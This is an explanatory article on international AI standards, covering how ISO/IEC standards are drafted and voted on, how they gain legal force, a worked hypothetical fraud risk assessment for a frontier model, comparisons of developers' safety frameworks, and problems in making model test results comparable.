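# International standards for AI risk assessment, designation of systemically important AI, and transparency

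## What standards are, who writes them and how they come to bind

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are agreed documents that set out how to do recurring tasks in the same way everywhere, such as naming the parts of an AI system, running a risk assessment, or deciding what to record about a model and for whom. Standards bodies write them through a formal consensus procedure. They began this work before most AI laws existed, and the laws now rely on it. A parliament can order a company to manage the risks of its AI, but it seldom has the staff to specify adequate risk management for every kind of system. A company that sells one model in sixty countries also cannot easily follow sixty different sets of requirements.

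Governments want help with three jobs in particular. The first is assessing how dangerous an AI model is, by a method that others can check. The second is deciding which models, services or companies matter enough to carry extra duties (a formal decision of this kind is called a designation). The third is showing people outside the company what a model can do, what its developer did about the risks, and whether a given picture or text came from a machine. How much a standard can help depends on what kind of document it is and who has a reason to follow it.

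### What counts as a standard

There is no single agreed definition of an international standard. The definition closest to legal practice comes from a 2004 guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that sets rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, with the aim of achieving the best possible order in a given field. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, adopts this definition for a study based on interviews with 50 people who write or use AI standards. It rejects a wider definition from political science, which counts any expert body's rule that fixes the quality of a product or practice in law or in fact, because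 that definition would also cover business consortia, open-source communities and much else.

Standards differ from other documents mainly in their consensus and recognition. An AI developer's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, may be stricter than anything from ISO, but it isn't a standard in this sense because a single company wrote it and can change it alone.

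Standards also differ in the problem they solve. Some make products work together, as when railways agree on a track gauge so that trains can run on each other's lines. AI has produced little demand for standards of this sort because one company's model rarely has to plug into another's. Exceptions include standards for moving data between cloud services or building AI into telephone networks. Other standards limit harm to people who had no part in a transaction, which economists call an externality. Pollution is the textbook case. Most work on AI standards, including those on safety and bias, aims to limit this kind of harm. Roberts and Ziosi add that one jurisdiction's rules can also spill over onto companies elsewhere, as EU rules often do, and that a common standard reduces the resulting legal conflict. Many AI standards try to reduce both the harm and the legal conflict.

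This difference determines who will adopt a standard voluntarily. A manufacturer whose plugs fit no socket loses sales, so it needs no law to make it comply. A developer that skips an expensive safety test saves money, while any resulting harm falls mostly on others. It will usually adopt a safety standard only if a regulator, a customer or its reputation makes skipping the test expensive too. The interviews offer limited support for this. Interviewees described low take-up of international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, as an exception that companies have begun to use. No public dataset records who follows which standard, so these impressions are about the best evidence available.

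ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard, which means it sets the steps an organisation must take but not the results its product must achieve. A company can follow every step and still release a model that fails at something important. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* quotes Luis Aranda, an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as saying that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". Finding such failures requires technical specifications, which are detailed requirements or test methods and go out of date much faster than process standards.

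### Who writes them

ISO and IEC are associations of national bodies, and each has one member per country. The third large international standards organization, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Its AI work has mostly concerned the use of AI inside networks.

The main committee for standards on AI in general is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, which is ISO and IEC's joint technical committee for information technology. According to ISO, SC 42 was created in 2017. It writes standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with products containing AI.

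The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), the procedural rules for both organisations, give each country one vote in the joint committees, whatever the size of its population or AI industry. If a country has one national body for ISO and another for IEC, the two must send a single delegation. National bodies choose their level of participation in each committee. A participating member, or P-member, must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, and loses that status if it fails to do so. An observing member receives the papers and may comment.

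Countries vote on standards, but individual experts draft them in working groups. National bodies appoint these experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of their country. Many work for employers with a stake in the outcome. The rule of one country, one vote therefore governs the ballot but has much less influence on the first draft, which is one reason for the complaint that large companies dominate the process.

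In the United States the national body is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which also runs the secretariat of SC 42. INCITS, a committee accredited by ANSI, develops the American position on information technology. Europe also has regional bodies. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, write standards for the European market, often by adopting ISO and IEC texts, and their joint committee, JTC 21, handles AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association rather than a federation of national bodies. It has published AI standards such as IEEE 7003, on bias in algorithms.

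Several organisations issue agreed rules without being standards bodies in this sense. The OECD is an organisation of governments, and its 2019 AI Principles have the formal support of its 38 members, the EU and nine other countries, according to *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which lobbies for business. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision does similar work on rules for banks. Both publish what they call standards, but public authorities negotiate these among themselves and then commit to putting them into national rules, without a ballot of national standards bodies. The Board and the Committee are relevant to AI because they have long experience of deciding which institutions are too important to treat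 like the rest, which ISO has never done.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 42007 is a good standard to track because it is halfway through development. It will offer guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes, which are procedures for showing that an AI system meets a requirement. SC 42 is developing it with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) lists it in *International Standards on AI* as a draft open for comment through national standards bodies until 3 November 2026.

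A project of this kind starts as a new work item proposal, which a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations may file. The P-members vote on it by correspondence for twelve weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of them must promise experts to do the work (four in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members). A "no" vote without a stated reason does not count. A working group then drafts and revises the text until its experts agree.

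Next comes the committee stage, where most of the argument is supposed to happen. Members have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on the draft. The committee must answer every comment, and new drafts follow until the chair finds consensus. Consensus does not require unanimity, only general agreement and the absence of sustained opposition, on a substantial issue, from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides whose opposition is important enough to count, and need only try in good faith to resolve it. Objectors can appeal but have no veto. If the chair is in doubt about a revised draft, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

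ISO/IEC 42007 is now at the enquiry stage, a twelve-week ballot in which all national bodies may vote, including those that take no part in the committee. For the draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

A draft can pass the first test and still fail the second. Suppose 30 P-members vote, 21 for and 9 against, and nobody else takes part. The 70 per cent in favour meets the two-thirds requirement, but the draft fails because 30 per cent are against, which is more than a quarter. If six countries from outside the committee also voted yes, the nine negatives would be exactly a quarter of 36 votes and the draft would pass. It would also pass without those six votes if three of the nine objectors had sent no technical comments,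 because their votes would not be counted, leaving 6 negatives among 27 votes, or 22 per cent. When only P-members vote, a draft needs three-quarters of the counted votes. A minority can block an AI standard with a little over a quarter of the votes if it gives technical reasons for them.

If an enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and usually sends it out as a final draft for a six-week vote, which applies the same two tests. The draft can't be changed technically after that point, and it is published within six weeks of approval.

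ISO committees used to choose a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project, and the list of new work items for June still included proposals on the 24-month track (ISO, 2026). In a circular of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced that these tracks would end on 5 October 2026. Every project now has 36 months from registration to reach the approval stage, and an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The central office automatically cancels any project that misses the limit. Comment periods and ballots, including the vote on the proposal, take 38 weeks at their default lengths, so most of the time goes on drafting and answering comments. A standard registered in October 2026 could still be awaiting its final vote in October 2030, which helps explain why critics find the procedure slow for AI.

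Some ISO documents can be published faster than a full international standard. When a subject is still developing, a committee can publish what ISO calls a Technical Specification after an eight-week ballot and a two-thirds vote. For an urgent market need, it can issue a Publicly Available Specification by simple majority. Both may contain requirements, but ISO allows competing specifications on the same subject, so the faster routes sacrifice some uniformity. The May circular also describes a new procedure for adopting documents written elsewhere as full international standards, provided they fill a recognised gap. This could be the more useful change for AI, because so many test methods come from outside ISO.

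### How a voluntary document comes to bind

ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards. Their force comes from outside ISO, and its strength varies a good deal with how they acquire it.

The simplest way for a voluntary standard to become binding is for a legislature or regulator to cite it in law and require compliance. Regulators like this because it spares them from writing technical detail that others have already worked out. ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* recommends standards to regulators for much the same reason, as ready-made specifications that also work across borders. Even ICC, a business lobby, accepts that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot extend the law or stand in for a government.

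The European Union prefers to encourage the use of standards rather than require it. The AI Act, its general law on AI, states requirements in broad terms, and in May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the detail for high-risk AI systems. A standard written on such a request, such as EN 18286 on quality management, is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the company as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but it must then make the case itself, which few will want to do. An ISO standard has no such effect in the EU by itself, however widely companies use it elsewhere. The European standards bodies must first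 adopt it.

Presumption of conformity is important enough that lacking it causes problems. According to White, some European organisations argued at a 2026 summit on AI standards that they could not comply effectively with the AI Act without the promised standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, written for the transport industry, explains that under this law AI Act standards will also provide a presumption of conformity with the EU's machinery rules until the machinery sector has its own standards.

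Pressure to adopt a standard can come from customers instead. If a large buyer insists on a certificate from an independent auditor, its suppliers will get one, and so will their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi cite research that calls this the "New Walmart Effect". They doubt that it will work as well for AI, and their reason seems sound. Hospitals, banks, schools and software firms all buy access to the same few models, so no single buyer has as much influence over a model's developer as a supermarket chain has over a farm. Governments are a partial exception because they buy so much, and ICC urges them to use international standards rather than national ones in their procurement rules.

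The last route is trade law, which binds governments rather than companies. Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A WTO committee has set six principles for judging whether a standard is international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. The ISO and IEC procedure exists partly to satisfy them. But Article 2.4 has a wide exception, which lets a state depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective. The agreement counts safety and national security, the usual reasons for regulating AI, as legitimate objectives. Roberts and Ziosi note that national rules diverge in practice as a result. For AI, the article probably gives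 states a reason to start from the ISO text but does little more.

### Frontier AI, general-purpose models and systemic risk

The terms "frontier AI" and "general-purpose AI model" are easy to confuse. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can drop out of the category within months without changing. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. Nearly all frontier models meet this legal definition, but so do many far less capable models. The Commission's 2023 request did not cover general-purpose models. ICC describes a code of practice as a bridge for these models until formal standards are available.

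Systemic risk is harder, because three bodies of law use the phrase and mean different things by it.

| Body of law | Where the risk comes from | What makes it systemic |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models | A significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale along the value chain |
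| EU Digital Services Act | The design, functioning or use of very large online platforms and search engines | No general definition; the law lists illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections and public debate, public security, public health, minors and well-being |
| Financial regulation (here the EU law on the European Systemic Risk Board) | Disruption in the financial system | The potential for serious damage to the real economy and the internal market |

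In finance, systemic risk is the risk that a breakdown spreads because institutions owe each other money or depend on the same services. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can pose a systemic risk even when it works exactly as its owner intended. The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which someone has to test. A risk can therefore be systemic in one sense but not the others. If most banks in a country ran their fraud checks on one modest AI service, an outage could be a systemic risk in the financial sense, even though the model had no high-impact capabilities and no platform was involved.

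## Assessing the risk of a frontier model by a common method

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is the general international standard on managing risk. It is meant for any organisation and sets out one sequence of steps: set the context and the criteria for judging risks, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate them against the criteria, treat the ones that are too high, and monitor what happens. SC 42 adapted it to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), which follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds guidance where AI makes a difference. Some entries add nothing, such as the one for the principle that risk management should be structured and comprehensive, which reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

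Both documents contain recommendations rather than requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against them. The British edition of the AI standard, BSI's *Information technology* (2024), reproduces the text of a European standard dated February 2024. European adoption does not by itself create a presumption of conformity.

Standards define "risk" in different ways. In ISO 31000 it means the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can be good or bad. In product safety standards it means the probability and severity of harm. ISO/IEC acknowledges in a note that the difference often confuses users. It matters for a frontier developer because, under the first definition, harm to strangers counts only if avoiding it is among the company's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of unsolved questions at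 each step of risk management, therefore takes its sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but gives priority on content to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety.

### Context and criteria

An organisation first records the system it is assessing, the system's intended uses and boundaries, and the people who will use it or may be affected by it. It also writes down its risk criteria, which it will later use to judge risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) lists what these criteria should cover under ISO/IEC 23894, including how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to combine the two into a level of risk, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to treat several risks that occur together or in sequence. Writing the criteria first makes it harder for a company to choose its limit after seeing the result.

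A frontier developer has trouble with the first record because its model has no single intended use. It knows how its own staff use the model, and it can learn something about outside uses from contracts and from monitoring after release. It should also list foreseeable misuse, but *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) reports that most organisations do not do this systematically. The boundary is just as hard to draw, because another company may retrain the model and build it into a product, and there is no standard method for listing who depends on whom.

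A hypothetical example with invented figures shows the steps. A developer plans to release a model that writes fluent messages and imitates voices. It fears that criminals will use the model to send companies false payment orders. The developer limits the assessment to this kind of fraud in one country over one year and measures severity in euros lost. It sets a risk tolerance of €15m for the average yearly loss from all such fraud, whether or not the criminals used the model. A risk tolerance is the level of risk, fixed in advance, above which an activity may not go ahead without further safeguards.

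### Identifying risks and their impact on people

To identify risks, the organisation looks for sources of possible harm, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. The findings usually go into a risk register. *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, says the register should also give the scope and assumptions behind the search, the methods, and the changes from one version to the next, so that an auditor can retrace the search. In the fraud case, the source would be the model's ability to imitate a known voice, the event would be an employee's payment to a criminal, and the consequence would be a loss of €2m. Existing controls would include the bank's checks on unusual transfers.

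Engineers have several methods for this search. In a hazard and operability study, they use prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to work out how each part of a process could depart from its design. With a fishbone diagram, they start from a harm and work back to possible causes, which helps where there is little history. Frontier developers rely more on red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find failures, and on threat modelling, which traces how a particular kind of attacker could cause harm with it. Incident databases also help, but many depend on voluntary reports, so their entries reflect what caught public attention more than what is most likely or most harmful.

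ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, adds an impact assessment, which starts from the people an AI system may affect rather than from the organisation's objectives. It gives guidance on when to carry out the assessment and what to document: the system and its data, the setting in which it will be used, the people and groups with a stake in it, the foreseeable benefits and harms to them, and the organisation's planned response. In the fraud case, the assessment would include effects that a total in euros leaves out. An accountant may lose her job for approving a false payment, and a small firm may not survive a loss that a large one could easily absorb. The same voice feature might also help people who have lost their speech.

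These findings belong in the register and the later analysis, but ISO/IEC 42005 provides no formula for calculating a level of risk from them. Similar tools share a more basic weakness. *Open Problems* (Ziosi et al.) notes that the tools leave their dimensions, such as well-being, fairness or privacy, so open-ended that organisations are unsure which to apply.

### Analysing the risk

Analysis turns an entry in the register into a level of risk. The organisation estimates likelihood and severity, examines how well existing controls work, and records its methods and the uncertainty in the result. For the fraud case a simple formula is enough:

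average yearly loss = attempts × share that succeed × loss per success

Before the release, criminals make 100 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed and each success costs €2m, so the yearly loss is €10m. The developer expects 300 attempts a year and a success rate of 8 per cent once the model is available, which would raise the loss to €48m. The extra attempts alone would raise it to €30m, and the higher success rate adds the other €18m.

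A developer's own tests mainly help to estimate the success rate. They might show that employees believe the model's messages more often than a human fraudster's. But they cannot be used to predict how many criminals will use the tool, which depends on policing, the price of the service and what rival models offer. Ziosi and colleagues point out more generally in *Open Problems* that capability tests do not measure risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to use the results to estimate it.

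Researchers have begun to build such estimates. One method in the review breaks an attack scenario into a sequence of events and estimates each event as it would be without AI. It then uses benchmark results as a rough guide to how much AI changes each event, and combines the figures. Researchers have used this method to build nine models of cyber risk. Where no data exist, experts have to supply the estimates, and the review finds the use of expert judgement for frontier AI underexplored.

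### Evaluating and treating it

In ISO's sense, evaluation means comparing the analysed risk with the criteria, rather than testing the model. The developer compares the analysed risk of €48m with its criterion of €15m and finds the risk too high. ISO 31000 then allows several responses, including further analysis, treatment and no action. Whichever it chooses, the organisation should document and communicate the outcome, and the appropriate level of management should validate it.

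Treatment means changing the risk. Guide 51 ranks safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. This is because design features tend to keep working, while guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. For a language model, removing hazardous material from the training data is the nearest thing to safe design, and filtering the model's outputs is closer to a guard. The organisation should record why it chose a measure, how it will implement it, and how much risk remains.

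Suppose the developer adds identity checks and a filter that together stop 60 per cent of attempts. Of 300 attempts a year, 120 get through. If 8 per cent of these succeed and each success costs €2m, the expected cost is €19.2m a year. This residual risk is still above €15m. Under Guide 51 the developer evaluates the risk again after treatment, so it must add safeguards, hold back the voice feature or not release the model. To bring the risk down to €15m, the safeguards would have to stop about 69 per cent of the 300 attempts. Even 60 per cent would be hard to establish, because many safeguards for frontier AI are recent and have little record in real use.

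### Uncertainty and monitoring

The number of attempts is the weakest figure in the calculation, and the decision depends on it.

| Attempts a year (invented) | Average loss without safeguards | Average loss with safeguards | Against the €15m tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €24m | €9.6m | Below |
| 200 | €32m | €12.8m | Below |
| 300 | €48m | €19.2m | Above |
| 400 | €64m | €25.6m | Above |

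The result changes at about 234 attempts, so if the developer's experts can agree only on a range of 150 to 400, the figures will support either decision. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes this as a general difficulty with emerging AI risks. Past evidence is scarce, models change quickly, and behaviour in tests does not always predict behaviour in use.

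One remedy is a safety margin, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. A margin of one-fifth would lower the working limit to €12m, and a forecast of 200 attempts would then fail too. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé emphasise reducing vulnerability more than refining the forecast. If companies confirmed every large payment by calling a number they already had, losses would fall whether criminals made 150 attempts or 400. But a model developer cannot bring that about alone, so the advice is more for governments than for the company doing the assessment.

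The wording of the criteria can matter as much as the forecast. At 200 attempts, the average loss is within the tolerance. But if attempts succeed or fail independently, the loss will still exceed €15m in about three years out of ten. The model would therefore meet a tolerance for the average loss but not one that allowed a loss above €15m only one year in ten.

The result also depends on the baseline, because many developers assess only marginal risk, the increase over a baseline. If the developer had set a limit of €15m on the increase, even the forecast of 300 attempts would pass, because €19.2m is only €9.2m more than the original €10m. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. If the baseline moves, risk can build up unnoticed. For example, if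 three successive models raised the yearly loss from €10m to €19.2m, €30m and then €44m, each increase would stay below €15m while the total more than quadrupled.

Monitoring, the last step, can replace some of these guesses with counts. The organisation compares what it predicted with what happened and reopens the assessment when the system or its surroundings change. A developer should choose carefully what to count. Suppose it forecasts 200 attempts, releases the model with its safeguards, and criminals make 300. The average loss is then €19.2m, but in about one year out of four the loss will be €14m or less. A first year like that would wrongly seem to confirm the forecast. A count of attempts would reveal the error much sooner than a total of losses, but the developer would need data from banks and from the companies that build on its model.

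ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 prescribe these steps but not the €15m, the size of the safety margin or the baseline, all of which the developer chose.

### How developers' own frameworks compare

The safety frameworks of the best-known developers address some of the same issues as international standards, but in a different way. A typical framework sets a capability threshold for each of a few severe risks. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards.

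Aviation and frontier AI differ most in their criteria for acceptable risk. In aviation, the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A capability threshold for an AI model usually describes something the model could do or help someone do. It does not include a probability, and the resulting harm depends on who has access to the model and what defences they meet. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether a given level for biological weapons represents as much risk as the same level for automated AI research. Developers seldom explain their thresholds. Anthropic was among the most explicit, and it said it had modelled its levels loosely on American rules for handling dangerous biological material.

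The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of risks, whereas ISO 31000 prescribes searching for them. OpenAI and Meta publish conditions for adding a risk to the list, including that it be plausible, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep attention on catastrophes but could exclude harm that builds up slowly.

In other respects the standards are behind company practice. Anthropic and Microsoft use a quick first assessment to decide whether a model needs a deeper one. Google tests models together with the kind of tools users are likely to attach. Some companies have channels for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI provides for outsiders to stress-test its safeguards. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 contain little or nothing on these practices, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the standards'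 approach with the companies'. Much of that requires only drafting, since a committee could add incident channels to a standard without new research. Connecting a capability threshold to a probability of harm is much harder, because it needs evidence that developers mostly lack.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* by scoring the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one and had done so. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published a framework. The researchers applied 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, on a scale from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers each gave initial scores for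 part of the criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with the best provisions combined |
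|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Companies could improve their governance considerably by copying one another, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal audits. In analysis and evaluation, even the companies' best provisions combined score only 39 per cent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

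Risk tolerance is part of that weak group, and no company scored as high as 25 per cent on it. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. xAI's figure for misuse is more than one hundred deaths or over $1bn in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

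All of these describe how bad an outcome would be but not how likely it is. xAI's figure, for example, does not distinguish a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of $1bn in damage, which averages $1m a year, from a one-in-ten chance, which averages $100m. None of the 12 companies combined severity with probability, and none documented how it set its tolerance. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. No company committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of successful attacks on its filters.

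These scores cover only published frameworks, so a company may be stricter in practice than on paper, or may break its promises. A company earns points for making a commitment, regardless of its quality, so a threshold far too high to catch anything could still earn points. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by SaferAI, the organisation where the researchers worked, and its staff also took part in the Oxford comparison, so the two studies are not independent. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Other assessments with broader criteria rank Google DeepMind well above Meta, while this one puts Meta a point ahead. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the rankings, because checking whether a document contains a probability takes little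 judgement.

### What no standard yet solves

Better compliance with ISO 31000 would not close every gap. *Open Problems*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists 30 problems in the stages from planning to evaluation. It attributes at least 13 to a poor fit between frontier AI and established risk management, and far fewer to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Problems of poor fit are hard for standards bodies to resolve because these bodies are better at codifying settled practice than at developing new practice.

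Combining risks is one of the harder problems. A developer may assess fraud, biological weapons and discrimination separately, but it has to make one decision about the model. Established methods include a weighted sum of all the risks, and a rule that lets one risk rise if others fall by at least as much. That rule might work if the model in the fraud case also helped banks to stop €10m of fraud a year. It fails when the developer has to compare euros with deaths or unequal treatment, because there is no agreed unit for comparing them. There is also no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should block a model whose other risks are low.

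Cost-benefit analysis, which some frameworks touch on, does not solve this problem, because it works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. Several developers and researchers favour the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The method comes from industries with mature technology and well-understood hazards. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on one for frontier AI could create a false sense of safety.

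The timing of decisions based on a risk assessment is also unsettled. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and outsiders know little about how they decide on internal use. An assessment made only to decide on public release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use before then.

### Two projects in progress

In the United States, INCITS has begun work on a standard specifically for frontier AI, INCITS 594, *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. According to ANSI's announcement *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (16 June 2026), the standard is limited to distinct risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems pose to public safety and security, such as advanced cyber or biological threats. It is intended to cover the full cycle of managing those risks.

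In June the committee was still inviting people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part, and the project had no fixed year of publication. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, endorsed the project in the announcement and was due to chair a session on it at ANSI's summit in July. Developers know these models best, but they also have the most to gain from a lenient standard. INCITS 594 is an American project, so it would need a separate proposal and ballot to become an ISO/IEC standard.

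China is leading a different international project. 王 and 曹 (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, a report for Chinese state television dated 24 November, describe a guide on responding to the risks of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. The guide covers risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which an attacker corrupts a model, for example through its training data. China is drafting it with several other countries, and 王 and 曹 call it the first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The guide is still a proposal, so publication could be years away.

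The two projects overlap less than their titles suggest. The fraud case, with its imitated voices and losses in the tens of millions, would fit the Chinese guide but probably not INCITS 594. China also has many people in a position to influence the text, which may matter more than its single vote. An official at China's market regulator told the reporters that it had registered nearly 400 experts for ISO/IEC work on AI and had members in every working group of SC 42.

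### Who sets the tolerance

A risk tolerance determines how much harm some people may suffer so that others can sell or use a product. Setting one is a political choice, which is a good reason not to let standards bodies do it. Nobody elects their committees or the experts, many of them from industry, who write the drafts.

In older industries, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. In British nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Setting such limits is a political decision, and so is choosing how to measure harm. For example, an assessment that measures fraud only in euros treats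 a €2m loss to one bank as equal to a loss of €20,000 by each of a hundred pensioners.

A standard can still be useful without setting the risk tolerance itself. It could require a company to state its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, justify it, name the person who approved it and record every later change. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 already recommend, but do not require, that top management hold final responsibility, distinct from the role of oversight bodies. Evidence from Stelling and colleagues suggests that none of the 12 frameworks they scored would meet a firm requirement of this kind. Once the figures were public, a regulator or an insurer could compare one developer's €15m with another's €50m and ask for the reasons.

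But a company could also comply in full by stating a tolerance of €500m, giving its reasons and obtaining its chief executive's signature. The chief executive answers to the board and the shareholders, while most of the fraud victims are neither shareholders nor customers. When the harm falls mainly on outsiders, a public authority therefore has to set the limit, or at least have the power to reject the company's own. Some researchers propose panels that include members of the public to inform the choice. These could help, but someone would still have to appoint the panel and act on its advice. The duty to state a tolerance is still worth having, because an authority can reject a company's figure only if the company has stated one.

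## Making test results comparable

Even if a public authority set one risk tolerance for all developers, it could compare their results only if they measured their models the same way. In the fraud case, the developer expected 8 per cent of attempts to succeed, which put the yearly loss with safeguards at €19.2m, above the €15m tolerance. Suppose a competitor has an equally capable model but tests it without the web search its customers will have, and measures a success rate of 4 per cent. The competitor would forecast a loss of €9.6m, and its model would pass. Both companies could say they followed ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which leave the choice of test to them.

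Even without fraud, test results can mislead about how AI performs in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites two reasons given by more than a hundred experts in the International AI Safety Report: some scores are inflated, and some tests differ too much from the real setting.

### Benchmarks, red teaming and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, builds benchmarks from a taxonomy, a data set and an evaluator, its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, explained at a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). For payment fraud, the taxonomy would list the kinds of fraud, such as false invoices and messages impersonating a chief executive. The data set would contain prompts asking a model to write such messages. The evaluator would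 be the person or program that judges whether a reply could fool an accountant.

Red teaming has no fixed list of tasks. Testers try whatever they think might work and change tactics when the model refuses, so they can find failures that nobody thought to put in a benchmark. But the number they find depends on their skill and the time they have. If one team finds ten failures in a model in a week and another team finds three in a different model in a day, those counts are weak evidence of which model is worse.

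A test harness is the software testers use to run a model on a test. It controls which tools the model can use, what information the model keeps from one step to the next, and what happens when the record of its work grows too long to process at once. Every score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

### What a protocol has to fix

A test protocol sets the rules for running and scoring a test. If the protocol doesn't specify the tasks, a company can pick ones that suit its model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. With the official harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the leaderboard's hidden games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones.

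Test results also depend on the kind of task. Models do best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because developers can train them on such tasks by trial and error. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

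A model's tools and harness can change its score by more than switching to a new model does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when it used a harness that Nvidia built.

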